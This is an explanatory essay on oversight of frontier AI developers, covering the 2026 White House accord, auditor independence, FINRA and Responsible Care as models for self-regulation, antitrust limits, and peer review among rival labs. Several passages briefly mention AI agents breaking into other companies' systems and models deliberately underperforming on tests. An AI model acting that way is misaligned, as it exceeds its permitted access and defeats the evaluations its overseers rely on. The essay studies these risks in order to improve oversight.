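# Safety standards set by AI companies: what independent auditors and board committees need in order to be real checks

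## What have AI companies promised, and what does independence mean?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, do much of the safety testing of those models themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six US technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document that calls for an external auditor for each company and a committee of independent directors to oversee the results. (Trump told US agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The document describes both the auditor and the board committee as "independent" but does not define the word, and the accord's value as a check on the companies depends largely on how that word is interpreted.

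### The accord and its dates

Sundar Pichai signed the accord for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Other guests at the White House lunch did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Jeff Bezos of Amazon, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord therefore does not cover every large American company that builds AI models.

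The accord has four "layers of controls and audits". On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories again and agreed dates for each layer, the broadcaster CNA reported, citing a White House statement.

| Layer | What each company should do | Dates agreed on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use, around cyber, biological and chemical threats; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a process for putting controls in place by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
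| Internal checking team | Make sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Obtain an independent assessment of whether the same controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the staff who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors; ensure that the company fixes what they find | "Aim to" hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 to review compliance with the accord |

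The companies also promised to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Some of the accord's promises predate it. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), agreed under President Biden, AI companies promised internal and external red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They intended those promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. Eastland noted in the Bloomberg article *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Anthropic and OpenAI had separately committed to independent evaluators before September 2026. The accord adds the internal checking team, the board committee and the word "auditor".

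An evaluation tests what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work, whereas an audit checks a company's claims and controls against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. A laboratory that measures how much a model knows about pathogens has evaluated the model, but it has not found out whether the developer's monitoring would detect someone misusing that knowledge. The third layer describes the work of an audit but lets an "auditor or evaluator" do it. It sets no criteria and does not require reporting to anyone outside the company.

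The accord's only test is whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company itself decides what is intended. Suppose a developer intends its monitoring software to sample one conversation in a thousand, and the software does so. An auditor who strictly followed the accord's wording could pass this control without asking whether one in a thousand is enough. Shared standards could fill this gap, but the companies that write them will also have to meet them.

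The legal publication National Law Review identified other gaps in the accord. The accord does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what makes an auditor independent, which testing methods to use or what a report must contain. The government neither selects nor approves the auditors. Companies do not have to publish audit reports, so the public may have to rely on a company's account of how its audit went. There is no penalty for a breach, no supervising agency and no certificate that a company could lose. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the day's terms for the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

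The December dates make the promises firmer in one respect, since an outsider can now say that a company is late. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The order of the dates is odd, though, because companies had four weeks to hire an auditor, and the deadline for minimum internal standards falls a month after that. An auditor could therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. In the statement as CNA quotes it, the companies are to hire "an external auditor", and only the board committee is described as "independent". That may be shorthand, but it leaves unclear whether the auditor must also be independent, and the document doesn't define independence.

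### Why a company's word is not enough

A developer knows far more about its models than anyone else. Its staff have seen the training runs, failed tests and incident logs, while customers and regulators have seen only the product and what the company chose to publish. The developer also gains from a favourable safety verdict. National Law Review observes that a company may have enormous financial reasons to release a model quickly, even when testing has found unresolved risks.

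Either condition would be tolerable alone, because people can reasonably believe an expert who has nothing to gain, and they can deal with an interested seller if they can inspect the goods. When both conditions hold, a company's claim that its controls work gives outsiders very little information, because a company with bad controls would say the same. Careful companies suffer too, since they have no easy way to prove that they are careful. This is probably a good part of the reason the industry itself has pressed for outside assessors, as Eastland reports.

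Publishing more would help only up to a point. Some details of a model's safeguards would be useful to attackers, others are trade secrets, and much of the rest means little to readers without specialist training, so someone has to examine the safeguards on the public's behalf.

Hindustan Times, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic recently disclosed incidents in which their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into other companies' systems. These admissions were damaging, which suggests that developers do not hide all bad news. But readers of such disclosures cannot tell how many other incidents the companies missed or chose not to disclose.

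It matters who does the checking, because a company knows its own systems best but also has the most reason to overlook their problems. The accord's first two layers are both self-checks, and even a diligent internal team works for the management whose product it examines.

Parties with a stake in the company can also act as a check, such as a business customer who tests a model before buying it, an investor, or a cloud provider that resells the model. They may investigate thoroughly because they stand to lose money, but they tend to look for faults that would cause them losses, which may not include faults that harm strangers. An investor who finds a problem after investing also has some reason to keep quiet about it.

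The accord's third layer seems to call for an outsider with no stake in the result. Whether an auditor qualifies depends on its contract and its other ties, because a firm that the developer picks and pays has a stake. National Law Review distinguishes such a firm from an auditor appointed by a government agency or other independent body, but accepts that the hired firm can still do a meaningful review. That seems fair, since the fee is a reason to want safeguards but does not by itself make the audit worthless.

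The board committee does not fit neatly into any of these categories, because directors are part of the company and owe it their loyalty. An "independent director" is a board member who has no job at the company and no material tie to it beyond the board seat. A committee of these directors checks the managers from inside the company.

### Independence in fact, independence in appearance

Financial auditors have long faced this problem and have the most developed vocabulary for it. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants, which writes an ethics code that accountancy bodies in many countries use, distinguishes two kinds of independence. Independence in fact, which the code calls independence of mind, is freedom from interests and pressures that would alter the auditor's judgement. Independence in appearance is the absence of ties that would lead an informed outsider to doubt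 that judgement.

The rule covers appearance because nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind. The public therefore has to trust an auditor that knows more than it does, much as it had to trust the company. But outsiders can see fees, shareholdings and former jobs, and a rule can forbid them.

An evaluator's actual independence may not match how independent they appear. An evaluator who used to work for a developer and still owns its shares may write an honest report, but few people will have reason to trust it. Another evaluator with no visible ties may be hoping for a job at the same developer next year.

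Evaluators can also appear biased against AI companies, a problem the accountants' code was not mainly written to address. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials distrusted many of the groups best placed to review AI models because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Believing that AI is dangerous cannot disqualify an evaluator, because hardly anyone who studies the dangers could then serve. The case is different for an evaluator who has publicly committed to the view that a particular model should never be released, because that evaluator has announced a verdict before the test. The standard is what a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude, and a politician's suspicion does not settle that.

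The same code lists five threats to an auditor's judgement. The most familiar is self-interest, where the auditor stands to gain or lose from the verdict. An evaluation firm that earned most of its income from one developer would face this threat with every report.

Self-review means judging work that one has designed, advised on or carried out. The AI industry began with self-review. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the developer as both the creator and the primary assessor of its technology. Hiring an outsider does not always prevent self-review. If a firm helps design a developer's misuse monitoring and later audits it, a bad finding would count against the firm's own advice.

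Advocacy is the threat that an auditor promotes a client's position so far that it can no longer judge the client objectively. For example, an evaluator might tell a legislative committee, at a developer's request, that the developer's safeguards are good enough to make a new law unnecessary. If the evaluator later audited those safeguards, it would have to contradict its testimony to fail them.

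Familiarity is the risk that a long or close relationship makes an auditor too sympathetic or too ready to accept what people say. An embedded assessor, an external evaluator who works inside the company for a period with access to internal systems or staff, would face this risk every working day.

Intimidation covers any pressure on an auditor, actual or perceived. A developer decides which outsiders see its next model before release, so an evaluator that expects to lose access over a harsh report is under pressure even if the developer never threatens it.

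A threat is not in itself a breach of the accountants' code, but the accountant has to judge how serious it is and then remove it, reduce it with safeguards or turn the work down. The accord contains no equivalent procedure for auditors or anyone else, although directors and the people who write standards face the same threats. A director whose wealth is mostly company shares has a self-interest problem, and so does an engineer who drafts a standard that her employer's next model must meet.

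### Competence, access and power to act

An auditor who passes every test of independence still needs three other things, and will fail as a check if any one of them is missing.

The first is competence. A large accounting firm might have strict rules on conflicts of interest but nobody who could tell whether a model had performed below its real ability during a test. The firm's conclusion would then be honest but of little use.

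Evaluators also need access. An expert who can only type questions into the finished product learns something about the product, but the accord's third layer concerns monitoring and detection inside the company. To assess those, the evaluator needs to see logs and internal systems and talk to staff. The accord contains no promise of this access.

Someone must also be able to act on what the auditor finds. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal that would require a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI has no commercial stake in the results. But it could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline, so the evaluation might only delay the release for a fixed period. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers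 only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep pace with every release.

Even without a veto, an auditor has some power to act if it may publish a bad report, take it to a regulator or refuse to sign a favourable one. The accord grants none of these powers. The internal team, which works for management, and the board committee must ensure that the company fixes problems. As National Law Review points out, the accord has no instructions for what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious problem.

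In practice, the four requirements can also conflict. Many of the people best able to examine a frontier model learned how at a frontier developer, and some still hold its shares or have friends on the team. Because the developer controls access, the evaluators who need the most access also have the most to lose by offending it. A strict ban on ties would shrink an already small pool of competent auditors. A company with four weeks to hire an auditor also has a strong incentive to pick a firm it already knows.

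## Can companies write the standards by which they will be judged?

An auditor compares what a company does with a written standard, so whoever writes the standard partly decides the result. The White House accord leaves that writing to the companies. Suppose they agree that a developer must test each new model, before release, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. They still have to decide how skilled the testers must be, how long the testers get, what result counts as a failure, and whether "release" includes use by the company's own staff. The same model could pass or fail depending on these choices, even if the auditor does an honest job.

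The people who write a standard also decide which harms it covers. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026), Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warn that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and did not examine jobs, privacy and inequality.

### Expertise, speed and self-interest

The main argument for letting companies draft the standards is that they know the most. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy observe that the people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way increasingly work in the private sector. They add that the science is unsettled, partly because models keep reaching top scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), which then can't be used to distinguish one model from another. An outsider drafting alone might demand something that nobody can measure,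 or choose a test that a developer can pass by training its model on the questions.

Companies can also move quickly. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, suggests updating the tests for frontier models perhaps every quarter because old tests go stale. Congress cannot rewrite a statute that often, and it has not yet passed one on frontier AI. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for outside oversight in September 2026.

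Critics mostly accept that AI companies have the knowledge to write safety standards, but object to their incentives. In a 2023 Marketplace interview, *Should the AI makers also be the AI regulators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, compared letting AI companies regulate themselves to asking oil and gas companies to solve climate change. Oil engineers know a great deal about emissions, but their employers earn money from the fuels that cause them. Her comparison supports taking evidence from AI companies but having somebody else decide on the standards.

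Self-interest can distort a standard in two ways. First, it can make the standard too weak, because each company voting on it will have to meet it, and the company's engineers already know which tests their next model would fail. If the companies need near-unanimous agreement, the standard will tend towards what the least careful company can meet.

A company that writes the standard can also make it too expensive for smaller developers. If assessing each model cost $10 million, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue per model, while one with $50 million would spend 20%. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, raised this objection to Amodei's proposals for mandatory assessments and audits. Ya Libnan quotes him calling them "regulatory capture", in which rules or regulators come to serve the industry they exist to restrain.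 He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs, but the many small companies that customise models for businesses cannot.

Smaller companies make the same charge. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez said he did not object to guardrails, only to who writes them and whose interests they protect. He competes with these labs and so has his own interest in the matter, as does anyone else with a commercial reason to read the draft closely.

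The blog AI Central applies the argument to the accord, which says that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" in time. If Congress did that, the blog argues, the six signatories would have written the law in advance and would already comply with it. The blog overstates how ready they are, because in December the companies were still promising to form checking teams and hire auditors. But its worry about codification is sound, since legislators who lack expertise often start from existing text.

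A standard can be hard on small companies without being strict about safety, so both complaints can be true. It could require hundreds of pages of documents and a permanent compliance office, which the big developers already have, and set its failure threshold at a level that none of their models reaches. It would then keep competitors out without making any model safer.

### How brokers policed themselves

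A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. US stockbrokers have had one since the 1930s. In the Maloney Act of 1938, Congress let brokers form such associations under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered with the SEC the next year. Decades later, NASD built and owned the Nasdaq stock market, so it had to discipline the dealers whose business its market depended on.

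A Nasdaq dealer bought shares from investors at one price, sold them at a slightly higher one, and kept the difference, called the spread. Dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that in most of the heavily traded stocks they examined, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. That kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar or more, even though competing dealers should have undercut one another. An investor who bought and then sold 1,000 shares lost at least $250 to the spread, when a spread of one eighth would have cost $125.

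The SEC investigated the NASD and reported in August 1996 that dealers had followed a shared convention on quotes, that the NASD had seen signs of this and failed to act, and that dealers had too much influence over the association's affairs. The NASD had also been lax about rules that dealers found inconvenient, such as the duties to report trades on time and to honour the prices they quoted. Yet it had vigorously pursued a group of small firms that dealers were losing money to and wanted stopped. These firms used an automatic system for small orders to trade against dealers who were slow to update their prices.

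The NASD had therefore been too soft on its powerful members and too hard on their small rivals, and critics of the AI companies' plans fear the same outcome. Much of the trouble lay in enforcement, so a well-written rulebook would not have prevented it. The SEC supervised the NASD throughout and did not prevent it either. Christie and Schultz found the pattern in trading records that outsiders could obtain. AI developers' test results and incident logs are mostly private, so outside researchers would have a much harder time finding a similar convention among developers.

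After the report, the NASD promised to spend more on enforcement and to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its boards. It had already moved its regulatory work into a separate subsidiary, and it later sold Nasdaq. In 2007 it merged with the arm of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated member firms to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the AI companies now cite as their model.

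FINRA's members fund it through fees based partly on their revenue, their trading and the number of people they register. A broker who dislikes a FINRA decision cannot withhold the fees, because firms that deal with the public must be members. Members elect some of its board's governors, with seats reserved for small, mid-sized and large firms. Public governors, who have no material tie to the industry, outnumber the industry's representatives.

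FINRA is a private organisation, but its decisions get their force almost entirely from federal law. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, and an expelled firm can no longer do business with the public. FINRA must submit proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can restrict or remove its powers.

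Even so, FINRA has many critics. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the firms that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to warn investors about high-risk brokers by labelling them "restricted". SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA applied the label to no firm in the first year, although at least 13 qualified by SLCG's own analysis.

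SLCG works for law firms in securities disputes, so it has some stake in brokers looking bad. Bennett's complaint is harder to dismiss because he ran the department he criticises. Together, this evidence shows that a self-regulator can have a government supervisor, compulsory membership and a public majority and still face credible complaints that it goes easy on its largest members. It doesn't compare FINRA with a government agency doing the same job, and government agencies can be lenient too.

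### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry took a different approach, writing standards for itself with almost no penalties for breaking them. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and public trust in chemical companies collapsed. Canadian producers started a programme called Responsible Care the following year. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, adopted it in 1988 and required its members to take part. Members promised to follow codes on pollution, plant safety, transport and dealings with neighbours, and assessed their own progress.

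Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed several thousand plants from 1987 to 1996 using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which US plants must report the toxic chemicals they release. They weighted the releases by toxicity, because some chemicals do far more harm per kilogram than others. They calculated how much pollution to expect from each plant, given its size and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its releases were above or below that figure. This allowed a fair comparison between members and non-members, even though the members were mostly large companies.

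They found that companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to be members. That alone would not discredit the programme, since dirty companies have the most to improve, but members also improved more slowly than non-members. Pollution fell across the industry during those years, so a member could truthfully report progress while falling behind companies outside the programme.

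King and Lenox blamed the lack of sanctions. The association did not expel members for breaking the codes, so a company could use the programme's name to improve its reputation and leave the expensive work to others. King and Lenox could not randomly assign companies to the programme, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with the claim that peer pressure and a shared code are enough.

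In two later studies, both from 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme, but that members had fewer accidents. One plausible explanation is that an explosion can destroy the owner's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, AI companies might write good joint standards for preventing the theft of their models but poor ones for preventing harm to other people.

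In the 2000s the trade body, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, made outside certification a condition of membership. Independent auditors now check whether each member has a management system that meets the programme's specification. That made it harder for a company to claim a system it did not have. But the specification covers how a company sets goals, assigns duties and corrects faults, and does not limit its emissions, so a plant with good procedures and modest goals can pass. King and Lenox's data end in 1996, before the change, so they cannot show whether certification reduced pollution. The accord's test of whether controls are "operating as intended" has the same weakness as this certification.

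Responsible Care also weakens the argument that companies can set standards faster than legislators can. Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years before the US trade body adopted the programme. The law required companies to publish the data that later showed how little the voluntary codes had achieved.

### From the Frontier Model Forum to a Standards Authority

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, which promised an advisory board and a public library of best practices. Only organisations that had developed and deployed a frontier model could apply, which left out academics, customers and civil society groups. Marketplace noted that the founders had set no concrete targets for judging whether the forum worked. Chowdhury called it a step in the right direction but said that companies could not and should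 not write the rules alone. The forum gave competitors a place to compare methods but had no power to make members adopt them.

Hassabis went much further on 14 July 2026 with a framework for a US standards body modelled on FINRA, under federal oversight and funded mostly by industry. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", the models would have to pass them before anyone could deploy them in the United States, whatever their country of origin.

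Hassabis is unusually frank in his framework about the problem of companies writing the tests they must pass. The labs would help to develop the first tests, but the body should eventually build its own "held-out" tests, which the labs never see and so cannot train for. He does not say who would decide when the voluntary phase should end, or by what date. Yoshua Bengio, who directs the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, told Fortune that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary system, but that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one. He also asked for independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

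The exemption for models below the frontier addresses much of Sacks's complaint about small companies, and Kahn reports that Sacks himself saw merit in the idea in July. But the thresholds would rise as models improve, so a model that needed review one year could be exempt the next while remaining just as able to help an attacker. Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that users can download and strip of their safeguards. A fixed threshold would keep those models subject to review, but over time it would also cover more and more small developers. The body would have to choose between these drawbacks, and companies on either side of the threshold would have a financial stake in its decision.

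Within days, news broke of a federal version. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg article. Technology companies and Wall Street firms, which feared AI-driven cyberattacks, would help to set the safety standards. Developers had reason to like the plan, since a standing body would at least have been predictable. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and it had asked OpenAI for significant changes to another model. Both companies considered the demands excessive.

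The SEC was a natural choice on paper because, as Kahn explains, it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate work to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. But that power concerns securities, and extending it to AI models would probably take an act of Congress. An agency of financial lawyers and accountants would also struggle to judge the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities. The plan left open which tests the body would run, who would fund it and what the SEC would do. It then stalled because a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

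Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's public call on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with the other two companies. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

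In October, a claim circulated that the Authority had formally launched. As of December 2026, neither the companies nor any major news outlet has confirmed it, so the Authority is best treated as a plan.

The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's framework and with the Authority as The Information and Stan describe it.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's framework | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
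| Supervisor | The SEC, which reviews rules and hears appeals | The federal government; no agency named | None planned |
| Power to punish | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not set out |
| Compulsory membership | Yes, for firms that deal with the public | Voluntary review at first, later compulsory for frontier models | No law requires it |
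| Board | Public governors outnumber industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives; proportions not given | Not announced |
| Funding | Fees that members must pay | Mostly industry | Not announced |

On present information, the Authority resembles FINRA mainly in its name and its list of tasks. With no supervisor and no duty to join, it would be closer to Responsible Care in its early years, although certified outside auditors would improve on self-assessment. A developer that found a draft standard too strict could threaten to leave, and the others would have to decide whether the stricter version was worth losing a member. Three of the accord's six signatories, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, do not appear among the Authority's founders.

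If the companies that write the standard also run the body that certifies auditors, they could exclude a demanding auditor without having to dispute its findings. A broker that FINRA's members tried to exclude in a similar way could appeal to the SEC, but an auditor turned away by the Authority would have no equivalent appeal.

The accord's January deadline for minimum internal standards may pass before the Authority exists, so each company will probably write its own standards first. When the companies later negotiate a common standard, each will have a reason to argue that it should resemble the procedures it has already paid for.

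### Who votes, who comments and who pays

FINRA's best-known remedy is a public majority on its board, which stops industry members from passing a rule by themselves if the public members vote together. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn, though, of "composition drift", in which the public members' own conflicts of interest change over time and pull the board away from public priorities. A professor might join an AI standards board with no ties to any developer and three years later have a laboratory that relies on a developer's donated computing power. Checking for conflicts only at appointment would miss this, so the body would need to repeat the check every year and let someone other than the industry choose replacements.

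Boards also tend to approve documents that other people wrote. If engineers on loan from the developers draft a 60-page testing protocol, a board of distinguished outsiders may have the votes to reject it but not the knowledge to see what is missing. The public members need technical staff who work for the body itself, and there should be limits on who sits on the drafting committee.

Bodies that write ordinary product standards let companies take part but limit their share of committee seats. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits such bodies in the United States, requires them to sort committee members by interest, for example into producers, users and people with a general interest. For safety standards, its usual benchmark is that no category should hold more than a third of the seats. On a 12-member committee for AI safety standards, developers would have at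 most four seats and would need to persuade members who do not sell models.

In AI, the hard part is sorting people into the categories. A cloud company that buys and resells a model looks like a user, but Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. If the committee counted their staff as users, developers and their investors could fill two thirds of the seats without breaking the rule. The categories would have to be based on financial interest. Some seats would then probably be hard to fill, because so many of the experts work for developers or own their shares.

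Open comment lets people without a seat on the standards body take part. The body publishes a draft, anyone may object, and the drafters must answer each substantive objection in writing. Anyone who thinks the process was unfair can appeal. A small developer could show that a requirement costs far more than its benefits justify, and a safety researcher could point out that a test is easy to cheat. The written answers matter most because they record which objections the drafters rejected and why. Large companies still have an advantage because they can pay people to write comments full-time.

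Comment periods usually last a month or more, which is slow for tests that change every quarter. Drafters could issue an urgent rule at once and let it lapse unless they confirm it after comment. Secrecy is harder to handle, because nobody should publish held-out test questions or detailed instructions for probing a model's knowledge of pathogens. But a standards body can still publish what a test is meant to establish and what counts as failing it.

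Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose splitting the work into three functions, separate in structure and funding from the start. Specifications define "safe" and "tested", infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for running tests, and evaluation is the testing of particular models. Only neutral funders outside the industry would pay for specifications, so that no AI company could use its money to influence the standards it must meet. The companies would instead pay for infrastructure that every evaluator could use, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that already maintains AI benchmarks.

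The proposal responds to a familiar problem. Credit-rating agencies took payment from the issuers they rated, and they lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. Hassabis wants industry money because large-scale testing needs scarce experts and a great deal of computing power. Writing specifications, where industry influence would do the most damage, needs the experts but far less computing power, so a government grant or an endowment could plausibly pay for it.

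Companies could still influence the standards even if the funding were separate. The people writing the specifications would have to ask developers what is feasible, and developers could overstate the difficulty. Companies that build the shared testing tools also affect what others can measure. If those tools can test whether a model answers dangerous questions but cannot track an agent through a task lasting several days, the specifications may ignore long tasks. Neutral funding may also be hard to find, since Congress can cut a grant and much private funding for AI safety comes from effective altruists, whom some Trump officials distrust.

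Chowdhury points to Meta's Oversight Board as an example of indirect company funding. The board rules on disputed decisions about posts on Meta's platforms, and Meta funds it through a trust. She told Marketplace that the trust, not Meta, allocates the money and decides who sits on the board, and that the board's decisions are enforceable. She also stressed that members are paid properly, since a body that relies on volunteers can recruit only people who can afford to work unpaid. A trust best protects a body that writes standards when the donor cannot stop funding it, because members would otherwise know that they depend on the donor's next payment.

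### What antitrust law lets rivals agree on

When competing companies write standards together, they are making an agreement, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They usually judge technical standards more leniently, under the rule of reason, by weighing a standard's benefits against its harm to competition. A shared test for biological risk or a shared form for reporting incidents would probably be lawful if outsiders could use it too and every company remained free to do more than the standard required.

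The leniency depends on a fair process. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the society's boiler-safety code. He helped shape an official-looking reply to an inquiry that cast doubt on a new rival's product, and his company's salesmen then told customers that the product was unsafe. The Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with recruits to vote down a plastic alternative, and the court refused them immunity from antitrust law.

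Congress gave standards bodies some antitrust protection in 2004. Courts must apply the rule of reason to their standard-setting work, and a body that notifies the government in advance is liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. The law defines a standards body as one with openness, a balance of interests, due process, appeals and consensus. Three developers drafting in private would have trouble qualifying. Even if they qualified, the law would protect the body they formed, not the developers themselves.

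The legal risk is greatest for the measures that some AI leaders now consider most important. Hassabis suggests that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs if the danger were serious enough. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have argued for shared limits on how capable AI systems may become relative to humans. Without a law behind it, a slowdown would be an agreement among competitors to hold back their products. The labs would presumably answer that competition itself makes the technology dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), where the society had banned competitive bidding on the ground that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and that a profession could not reopen the question by appealing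 to safety.

Antitrust law can give competitors more room to set rules together when a government agency supervises them. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let brokers keep fixed commissions, ordinarily a plain case of price-fixing, because Congress had given the SEC power to review them. A federally supervised AI body might get similar room if Congress gave its supervisor comparable authority. The Standards Authority, as reported, would have no supervisor. According to AI Central, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two agencies that enforce federal antitrust law, has described the labs' safety campaign as a strategy to lock out competitors.

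On 30 November Amodei asked Congress to consider making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one, and suggested letting the government stop a training run or a release. According to Ya Libnan, he argued that only a legal requirement would bind every developer. A statute would also spare companies from agreeing on a pause among themselves, the step that carries the most antitrust risk.

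## Can competitors check one another?

Frontier developers employ many of the people best able to test a frontier model, so one way to find competent outside reviewers is to have the companies check one another. In July 2026, Elon Musk of xAI suggested that rival labs review each frontier model before its release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. He repeated the idea in September at a conference in Los Angeles and included three or four Chinese companies. He argued that competitors, rather than the developer, would then judge each model and raise the alarm. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos* reports that he conceded the method was imperfect and that the other labs had not agreed to it.

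A competitor has the skill to find faults and may enjoy reporting them. But its rivals will also review it, which gives it a reason to be lenient. It is hard to predict which motive will be stronger, but American auditors and nuclear operators have decades of experience reviewing their rivals.

### Deloitte's review of Andersen

In 1977 the main US accountancy body set up a section for firms that audited companies registered with the SEC. Every three years, members had to undergo peer review, in which another firm tested whether they followed their own system of quality control, according to the Public Oversight Board (2002), the profession-funded body that supervised the programme. The reviewers read the firm's procedures and examined files from a sample of its audits. They then published an opinion on the whole system, which was "unmodified" if they found no serious weakness. By the late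 1990s, five firms audited nearly all large American companies, and they reviewed one another.

Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in 1998 and reported no problems. It was reviewing the firm again in late 2001, when Andersen's client Enron, an energy trader, admitted overstating its earnings and went bankrupt. The Los Angeles Times' *Arthur Andersen's Audit Standards Pass Review* reports that Andersen asked for additional scrutiny, and that Deloitte said it had independently decided to do more checks. Deloitte still found "reasonable assurance" that Andersen's quality controls met professional standards. It criticised the documentation of some procedures, communication with clients' audit committees, and the letters in which clients' managers vouch for what they have told the auditor. But Accountancy Age's *Andersen audits slated by DTT* (2002) reports that Deloitte's opinion was unmodified,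 even after it extended the review to Andersen's Houston office.

CNN (2002) reports that Andersen received this review on 31 August 2001. That date is more likely the end of the period the review covered, since Deloitte did the extra work after Enron's troubles became public.

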